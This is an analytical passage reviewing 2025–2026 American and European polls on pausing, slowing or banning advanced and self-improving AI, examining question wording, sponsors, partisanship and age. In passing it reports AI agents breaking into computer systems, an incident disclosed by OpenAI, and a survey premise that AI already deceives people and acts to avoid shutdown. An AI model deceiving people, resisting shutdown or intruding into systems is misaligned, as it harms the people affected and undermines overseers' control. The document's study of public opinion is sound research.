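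Demanding consent is difficult because no one could ever get it from everybody. If each person had a veto, nobody could build anything dangerous, however useful. A ban would also lack everyone's consent, because people who will die waiting for a cure have not agreed to wait. Consent therefore has to mean a decision by some body with the authority to decide for others. The Superintelligence Statement's phrase "strong public buy-in" suggests a collective decision of this kind, but the statement does not specify which public or how large a majority.

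Americans' elected government has chosen to let the companies continue. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended that choice by saying that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to know its ins and outs. AI researchers do understand the engineering better than legislators and are better placed to estimate the chance of a disaster, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide how much risk other people should have to accept.

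Congress could make that decision for Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. A treaty would cover more people, but even an ambitious one might give most of them little say. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would set the pace, and the other countries, with more than six billion people, would be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

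## How many people want AI development slowed or paused

Most of the people who would bear the risk of self-improving AI have no say in whether companies take it. Pollsters have asked some of them what they want, but the big national polls concern AI development in general, not recursive self-improvement (RSI). Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may fear losing control of it or may have another concern. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver says his main concern about AI is job losses, including his own, though he also mentions the robots in *Terminator*.

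### Five American polls from autumn 2026

Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. According to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), respondents could agree either that AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause or that developers should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. The 17-point lead for a pause is far too large to be sampling error, but support was just short of a majority.

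According to The Blaze, 17% of the same people thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of adults saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have been undecided. Others may have thought the benefits worth the danger, or doubted that a pause would help.

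YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS News over three days from 16 September, the day after Public First finished. *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Public First found that 48% of people wanted to pause AI, while YouGov found that hardly anyone wanted to stop it, most likely because the two polls offered different answers. YouGov let people choose a slowdown. Public First didn't, so people who wanted one had to choose a pause, continuation or "don't know". Many of those who chose a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if they could. "Stop" may also sound more permanent than "pause".

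*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In interviews held online and by phone from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The Los Angeles Times reports that 27% found the pace about right. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which makes the sample more trustworthy than one drawn from people who volunteer for online surveys.

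A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that 55% of Americans considered slowing AI development a good thing, 13% considered it a bad thing, and about a third gave neither answer. In the same poll, 73% put safety before staying ahead. Another poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September what they prioritised most in AI, and three quarters chose safety.

| Poll (2026) | What people judged | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Undecided or neither |
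|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Whether to pause or continue | Pause: 48% | Continue: 31% | 22% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Top priority in AI | Safety: 76% | Innovation: 12% | 11% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should happen to AI development | Slow down: most. Stop: very few | – | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Current speed | Too fast: 64% | About right: 27%. Too slow: 8% | About 1% |
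| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Whether slowing down is good or bad | Good: 55% | Bad: 13% | About 32% |

### Why "too fast", "slow" and "pause" are different answers

People who say AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want it slowed. They may think the real problem is that schools and employers are adapting too slowly, or that a slowdown would be worse because China would take the lead. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports the AP-NORC results for younger and older adults as the shares who think the technology "should be slowed". Some of those respondents surely do want that, but the figures are the shares who said AI was developing too fast.

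In March 2026, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. Being surprised by the pace of AI development is different from wanting it slowed, and the 51% could include people who were delighted by the progress.

People who want to slow AI down may disagree about how much. They could include someone who would be satisfied with Anthropic's 14-day wait and someone who wants superintelligence put off until 2040. A pause is more definite because work has to stop, but it could last three weeks or ten years, and it could cover every advanced model or only systems that build their own successors.

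People's answers also depend on whether they expect others to slow down. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that everyone would, but the Politico poll, as Landymore and The Blaze describe it, included no such assumption. Respondents could have rejected a pause because they expected China to carry on, or accepted one because they imagined everyone stopping together.

Questions about priorities produce the biggest majorities for caution, partly because people give up so little by choosing it. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers a May 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred rapid progress despite the potential errors. Few people want companies to make errors, so the 77% probably includes many who would oppose any actual restriction.

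A Fox News poll from December 2025 came closer to presenting voters with a real trade-off. Eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This is evidence that competition with China alone does not persuade most voters to support rapid progress. It is weaker evidence that they would accept falling behind, because they could believe the United States can be careful and still lead.

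### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

Public First polled Americans after the warnings from Anthropic's chief executive and former staff, so its poll doesn't show what the public thought beforehand. To measure a change, a pollster has to ask comparable groups the same question in the same words before and after. Several organisations have done this over longer periods.

| Question repeated in the same words | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
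|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: the government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |

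The Gallup figures come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which describes Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University. Attitudes toward AI improved from 2023 to 2025, then fell sharply in 2026, almost exactly to their 2023 level. The apparent trend therefore depends on whether a comparison starts in 2023 or 2025.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI's critics recently gained at least as much from people who had no opinion as from former optimists. In phone interviews with 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 11 points higher than a year earlier. The share who expected more good fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. The poll's trend tables show the same pattern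 for education, where "more good" lost 5 points and "don't know" lost 6. These are net changes, so they can't show how any individual's opinion changed.

Gallup and Quinnipiac also found different shares of people who are negative about AI. Gallup lets respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and in 2026, 52% chose this answer while only 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm. Gallup also asks about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, but many Americans evidently take a middle position when a pollster offers one. This preference would explain why "slow" was so much more popular than "stop" in the CBS poll.

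All of Quinnipiac's rise came before September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who said AI made them angry also rose before September, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in a survey that ended on 1 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident during that survey, which may have affected some of the answers, but the September calls for a slowdown came too late to affect them.

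None of these questions was about slowing AI down, and none was asked both just before and just after the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's figure seven months later was similar, at 64%, but this does not prove that opinion stayed the same.

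The Pew and AP-NORC results aren't directly comparable because the two polls treated uncertain people differently. Among people who gave a definite answer, 75% in the Pew poll and 65% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too quickly. Concern about the pace could have held steady or fallen by ten points, depending on how Pew's unsure respondents would have answered if they couldn't say they were unsure. However, it is hard to see why concern would fall after a summer in which AI agents broke into computer systems.

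Small differences between polls can also mean very little. In a poll for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, which implies roughly 65% of all adults. Three weeks earlier, the overall figure for a similar YouGov question was 71%. If two September polls had differed by that much, the difference could easily have been mistaken for a reaction to the news.

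The older polls are better evidence that the public was wary long before the companies' leaders spoke up. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Three months later, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. In August 2025, 67% of Americans said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

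Most of the public therefore already agreed with the September warnings when they came out. The warnings may have increased support for a pause in particular, because hearing the head of an AI company ask for a slowdown gives people a new reason to want one. However, there is no earlier result for the Politico question to compare with. Landymore reports that only 26% of respondents in that poll thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

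### Party and age

Majorities in both parties want caution, but the distance between them varies a great deal with the question.

| Answer (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| "Very concerned" about AI (Quinnipiac University, March) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Pause development (Public First, September; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
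| Safety is the top priority (*Trump and AI*, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Strict regulation of AI (Rutgers, July) | 62% | 57% | 5 |

Republicans seem less alarmed than Democrats, but most are still concerned. In the Quinnipiac poll, another 50% of Republicans were "somewhat concerned", bringing their total to 78%, compared with 89% of Democrats. According to the Los Angeles Times, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference by party, but Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with countries like China.

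The partisan gap on the speed of AI development was 5 points in YouGov's poll around the end of May and 22 points in AP-NORC's poll in late September. President Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two pollsters use different samples and wording, and the gap was already about as large as AP-NORC's in a March Quinnipiac poll that asked a different question.

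The Rutgers survey offers firmer evidence that politics can change what people think of AI, because it repeated its questions. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the parties had nearly swapped places, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident, while the figure for all adults had barely moved from 46%. The change of president in January 2025 is a more plausible reason than the great improvement in AI over that period, which can't explain why one party gained confidence and the other lost it. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, so Republicans who trust AI more do not necessarily want the government to leave it alone.

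Trump voters were split over a pause in the Public First poll, with 44% supporting one and 40% wanting development to continue. If they made up a third of the sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points, so it is unclear which side was larger. Kamala Harris voters supported a pause by 58% to 28%. Only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters were undecided, compared with 22% of all adults, so people who backed neither candidate must have been undecided much more often. That group probably includes many people who rarely vote.

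Polls differ on whether younger or older adults are more worried. In AP-NORC's September poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over, according to Pointer. YouGov had found the opposite in early May, when 79% of people aged 65 and over thought the pace was too fast and about a third of younger adults were satisfied with it, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 91% of Baby Boomers preferred slower progress, compared with 74% of Gen Z and 63% of Millennials. CBS found that opinions on AI did not closely follow either age or party.

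Part of this may be a real change among the young. In 2023, 30% of adults aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, ten points below the national figure. By 2026 the share was 47%, eight points above the national figure. In the last year of the series, this age group became more negative faster than any other. Jobs are one likely reason, because the share of the group who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% that year. Young adults who want AI slowed may care much more about finding work than about AI building its successors.

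Politicians have had little reason to act on any of this, because voters seldom choose between candidates based on AI. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since someone can worry about AI and still put the price of food first. But the result does suggest that a large majority for slowing down would put less pressure on Congress than its size implies. The poll predates the summer's incidents, so AI may rank higher among voters' concerns now.

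Voters who do care have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

### Decisions without human supervision

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) in its strict sense would mean AI systems making consequential decisions with nobody checking them. Rutgers researchers asked about such decisions in more familiar settings, surveying 5,154 adults online from 5 July to 1 August 2026 on whether AI should have a role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these cases. Between 45% and 54% did not want AI involved at all, depending on the decision. Most of the others would let it help, including 34% of respondents for hiring and 26% for parole.

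Most respondents (72%) had used at least one major AI tool, and 27% used one every day. Daily users were about as likely to say they were worried about AI (48%) as adults overall (50%). The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. Even a large error would leave support for unsupervised decisions very low.

Why people want supervision is less clear. Someone may object to an AI deciding on parole because it could be biased, or because a prisoner deserves a hearing from another person, and neither objection applies to an AI choosing training data for the next model. Quinnipiac came closer to separating these reasons when it asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Most Americans apparently would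 not give up human review just because an AI was more accurate. They could reasonably want a second opinion, since the human may catch some of the AI's errors.

They would therefore probably also want people to check AI research, though neither survey covered it. The Rutgers and Quinnipiac questions also assume that a human understands the decision well enough to overrule the machine. Conitzer warns that this may not be true of the people who approve each step of RSI.

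### Outside the United States

Public First put the same questions to people in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points in each. *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (Dima, 2026) reports that support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany. The gap between those two countries is a little larger than chance would normally produce, but in every country more people supported a pause than continuing.

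Americans' support for continuing AI development, at 31%, was at or very near the bottom of the range, even though the United States has most of the leading companies and the most to lose commercially from a halt. Americans were also more likely than average to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity (17%, compared with 12% across the six countries together).

In Europe and Canada, concern about the pace of AI mostly crossed party lines, Dima writes. She adds that in several of the countries, a substantial share of people would let their own country fall behind in AI if this allowed a safer and more responsible approach. But nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax. Falling behind may be easier for Germans or Spaniards to accept, since neither country is close to leading now.

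Gallup's international survey found that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This need not conflict with the results on a pause, because someone who likes using AI may still want companies to stop making it more powerful.

The six-country Politico poll covers three of the European Union's 27 members and leaves out China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is about what China's government and companies will do, which a poll of Chinese citizens could not predict. But without comparable answers from China, the poll shows only that a pause has more supporters than opponents in six wealthy democracies. Five of the six have far fewer frontier AI companies for a pause to restrain than the United States does.

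## Polls on superhuman and self-improving AI, and the effect of wording

Pollsters have rarely asked about AI systems building their own successors. The few direct questions about recursive self-improvement (RSI) come from surveys for ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that want strict limits on advanced AI.

### Direct questions about self-improvement

YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 63% supported prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve". In the same poll, 75% wanted to prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, and 60% AI that could become smarter than humans. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, describes the 63% as favouring a ban on AI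 systems that can make themselves "smarter or more powerful". Respondents may have pictured very different things, from a system that rebuilds itself unsupervised to a chatbot that learns from its users.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. One statement was that nobody should design AI systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". Of the respondents, 62% strongly agreed, 14% somewhat agreed, 6% disagreed and 18% were not sure. Because the statement combined four dangers, someone could have agreed out of fear of the weapons without having an opinion on self-improvement. The statement also appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", after several questions about human control, which probably encouraged people to agree.

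The third survey presented self-improvement as a possible reason not to develop advanced AI. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 59% considered "systems improving without human permission" a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, meaning AI that works on its own and performs as well as skilled professionals. For superhuman AI, 64% said the same of "systems improving beyond human intervention".

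Self-improvement was the least persuasive of the six risks for expert-level AI and the second least persuasive for superhuman AI, but the differences were small. The six risks, which ranged from mass unemployment to human extinction, all scored between 59% and 64% for expert-level AI and between 61% and 66% for superhuman AI. Many respondents may have been expressing a general attitude to AI rather than judging each risk separately.

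These surveys suggest that most people, when asked about it, dislike the idea of AI improving itself. But none of the three questions covered the automated research that AI companies already do under human supervision, so the answers don't show whether people object to that too.

Questions about superintelligence are more common than questions about RSI, but they are an imperfect substitute. Superintelligence is a possible result of RSI, but people who oppose superintelligence have a reason to oppose RSI only if they think it leads there. Many Americans may not think so. Bryson Gillette's description of superhuman AI included "designing even better AI systems" and said many researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI could take only months or weeks, but few respondents expected it to happen quickly. Someone could therefore want a ban on superhuman AI and see no harm in companies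 automating their research. People whose main fear is losing control of AI would probably object to both, so questions about superintelligence are most useful for estimating how widespread that fear is.

### Who makes up the 64% against superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute's main result from the 2025 survey was that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette reports that 30% said it should never be developed, which leaves about 34% who would accept it once developers had shown that it was safe. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted to wait for proof.

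The condition "until proven safe" makes it easy to agree, because someone who expects proof next year can choose the same answer as someone who thinks proof is impossible, and neither has to say how much evidence would be enough. The institute's Superintelligence Statement has the same weakness.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says only 5% supported the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those respondents chose the answer that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". About another 11% wanted superhuman AI to go through normal business processes, which also sounds like the status quo. Even if both groups are counted, only about 16% supported it.

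The survey also asked about approaches to advanced AI one at a time, so people could support several. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% supported both. Those people may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. Because of this overlap, the 64% doesn't measure how many people would choose a pause over regulation.

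Bryson Gillette also used 16 questions to test what respondents knew about AI's current abilities. It rated the knowledge of 24% of adults as high, 61% as moderate and 15% as low.

| View of superhuman AI | High knowledge | Moderate | Low | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only once it is shown to be safe | 72% | 64% | 49% | 64% |
| In between | 13% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% | 16% |

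Better-informed people were more cautious, but this may be partly because of how the test measured knowledge. It gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and fewer than half of respondents got either of these right. People who follow news about AI's dangers would score well and also have more reason to worry.

People who said they knew a lot about AI were less cautious. Among those who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of both daily AI users and low scorers on the test. Whether more knowledgeable people are more cautious therefore depends on how pollsters measure knowledge. The survey does not show that opposition to superhuman AI comes from ignorance, or that teaching people about AI would increase that opposition.

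### How a middle option changes the result

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much people's answers depend on the alternatives they are offered. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the think tank asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
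| Required safeguards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was required safeguards, though the description of the ban was almost the same. Voters favoured the ban by nearly four to one in the first case and rejected it by three to one in the second, so campaigners on either side could truthfully cite a result in their favour. Voters' preferences were consistent, with safeguards first, then a ban, then no regulation.

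Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was data centres with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet standards, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the standards. The ban was described identically both times. The standards included job protections such as retraining for workers, so some voters may have switched for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

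The word "ban" is also misleading here. Under the full question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), more powerful AI systems would be "made illegal for the time being", until research had proved them safe, which most people would call a pause. In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Since 21% preferred the ban to safeguards, at least 61% agreed with this principle but did not choose the ban.

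There are several possible reasons. People tend to agree with a statement when the only other choice is to disagree, and systems "more powerful" than today's could still be far less capable than a human. Some people may also think that companies should hold back without a law requiring it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found a hint of this in answers about AI that might have feelings. Members of the public leaned slightly towards saying developers should never build it, but were almost evenly split on whether governments should ban it.

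The wording also favored the safeguards option by saying that advanced models would have to include guardrails against extreme risks, including "evading human control". Respondents could easily take this to mean that the guardrails would work, which would leave little reason for a ban. The dispute over self-improving AI is about whether anyone knows how to build such guardrails. The 66% to 21% result is good evidence that voters prefer effective safeguards to a ban, but it doesn't show what they would choose if they thought the safeguards might fail.

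### Three polls from autumn 2026

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill soon after its sponsors announced it. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The results came out on 9 September, three days before Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for a slowdown, so the essay could not have affected them.

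The question covered both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, so the 68% doesn't show how popular either would be alone. Respondents could only support or oppose the bill, so many people who would prefer mandatory safeguards could still support a ban if the alternative seemed to be no federal law.

Bryson Gillette released its next survey under its own name in October 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm questioned 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the respondents, 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

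A year earlier, only 30% of adults had told the same firm that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Opposition may have grown since then, but the earlier question, unlike the later one, also let people say they would accept the technology once it was safe. Without that option, many of the people who chose it would probably say they were opposed.

The newest of these polls is from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the firm's results from slightly more than 2,000 American adults in November. Of these, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. In September, by contrast, CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

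The two results can be reconciled, since people could stop AI from advancing and keep the AI they already use. A button would also work instantly, cost nothing and presumably stop China too. Real policies have none of these advantages, so the 58% is better evidence of what people wish for than of which law they would support.

Blue Rose asked about futures that some people in the industry describe as a success. It found that 65% of respondents did not welcome a world without work, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". But in a Bryson Gillette poll the year before, 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. People seem to like what superhuman AI might discover much more than the society it might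 create. Pollsters are therefore likely to get more favourable answers when they describe cures than when they describe a world without jobs.

| Poll | What people judged | Supported the restriction | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI: never, or only once it is shown to be safe | 64% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
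| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or required safeguards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% | – |
| Blue Rose Research, November 2026 | A button to stop AI from advancing | 58% | – |

### What happens when only the wording changes

Comparing polls like these can't isolate the effect of wording, because the samples and dates also differ. The best way to isolate it is to give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, did this in a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019. It asked some people whether society should carefully manage "AI", others about "robots" and others about both. The choice of term made no difference to the answers. A change of wording therefore need not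 matter, but the proposal was so mild that few people could have objected to any version.

Some researchers have also tested whether people support a pause only because the question's wording favours it. In 2023 YouGov asked three versions of a question about pausing some kinds of AI development, and between 58% and 61% of respondents were in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked a more cautious version. One of YouGov's versions had said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for a pause, but Rethink Priorities' version said only that "some" had, and added that other leaders disagreed. In that poll, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

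Including the opposing view probably doesn't explain the drop by itself, since one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still got 60% support. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports 65.9% support for a similar question rewritten to present the critics' case.

The argument about competition with China has also had limited influence on opinion. A YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute in September 2023 tested five wordings of the "better us than China" argument for building superintelligence. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, most respondents rejected it each time, and 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In June 2026, however, only 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards after the institute warned respondents that China might carry on without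 restrictions. That was lower than support for any of the domestic safety rules the institute tested on their own.

Arguments for and against a pause seem to change support by about ten points at most, while changing the option offered instead of a ban changed it by 42. Readers of a poll should therefore first check which other options it offered.

The conditions attached to a pause may also matter a great deal. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in summer 2025, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16% opposed it. Support was 19 points higher than in the September 2026 Politico poll, where 48% chose a pause. Verasight called the pause temporary, said it would last until stronger regulations were in place, and attributed the idea to "some experts". Any of these could have made the pause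 more attractive.

### What sponsors and undecided people do to a poll

Most polls on superintelligence come from groups that want to restrict it. The AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 with the same wording, and the results were close. This is good evidence that the institute's respondents were not unusual, but not that its questions were fair, because a biased question would produce similar results for YouGov too.

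A sponsor influences a poll's results most by choosing which options to offer. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited until it is safe, and its survey offered that option. The AI Policy Institute asked about required safeguards, which won every time it offered them. Each organisation's preferred policy did well in its own poll, partly because both policies sound reasonable. AI companies would probably ask people to choose between different options, such as new restrictions and faster medical research.

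The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reports in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that respondents thought its poll was, if anything, biased in favour of AI. Their written comments were overwhelmingly negative, and the institute concludes that multiple-choice answers can miss how intensely many Americans hate AI. But people with strong feelings are more likely to write a comment, so the comments don't show how common that hatred is.

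Other respondents have hardly thought about the subject. Rethink Priorities worries about "pseudo-opinions", which people make up because someone asked. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey, 24% were unsure whether to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, compared with 14% who were unsure whether to require a way to shut AI down. Most people know what an off switch is, but many have never had a reason to form an opinion on superintelligence.

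A description helps people who know little about AI answer a poll question, but it also gives them most of what they know about the subject. About 44% of the adults in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey had used AI little or not at all. Respondents read that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations and that critics warned of "extreme risks", but also that it could bring "enormous benefits". Their answers are a reasonable guide to how the public might react to a short, fairly balanced explanation, but a poor guide to what people already believed or would think after a long public debate.

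### Why polls disagree about age

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Three months later, responses to the AP-NORC poll's question about the speed of development showed the opposite pattern by age.

One reason is that the polls asked different questions. The AI Policy Institute asked people to weigh excitement against concern, and a third of the youngest voters were neutral or unsure. A student who uses AI every day and worries about finding a job might well choose "neutral" there and still tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. People also worry about different things. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger Americans were less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, perhaps because they were more familiar with AI.

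How pollsters recruit people may matter even more. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can join. So did Blue Rose Research (2026), whose March survey of 6,594 people found that 36% of those aged 18 to 34 were pessimistic about AI, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC and Gallup recruit people at random, and both found more negative opinions among the young in 2026. Young adults who sign up for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, and those who click through without reading would make their whole age group look less worried.

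Timing also explains part of the disagreement. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had worsened most among young adults in 2026, so earlier polls may show an age gap that has since closed or reversed. But timing can't explain all of it, since the AI Policy Institute's poll is from the same year. The random samples are probably the better guide, but they don't show which age group worries most about self-improving AI.

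### How much AI matters when people vote

Few voters in The Argument's early-summer poll named AI as a top issue. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) similarly found on 19 and 20 July that 84% of likely voters named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue, which left at most 16% for AI and everything else. That poll ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

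AI may be becoming more important to voters. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a survey in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other in a year. But much of the concern was about jobs, so a candidate could appeal to these voters by promising to protect workers, without mentioning superintelligence.

Another poll suggests that AI companies' political spending could cost candidates votes. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), about three quarters would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from political groups backed by AI companies. Questions like this tend to exaggerate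 the effect on votes because they single out one fact about a candidate. In a real election, voters also know the candidate's party, and many never find out who paid for the advertisements.

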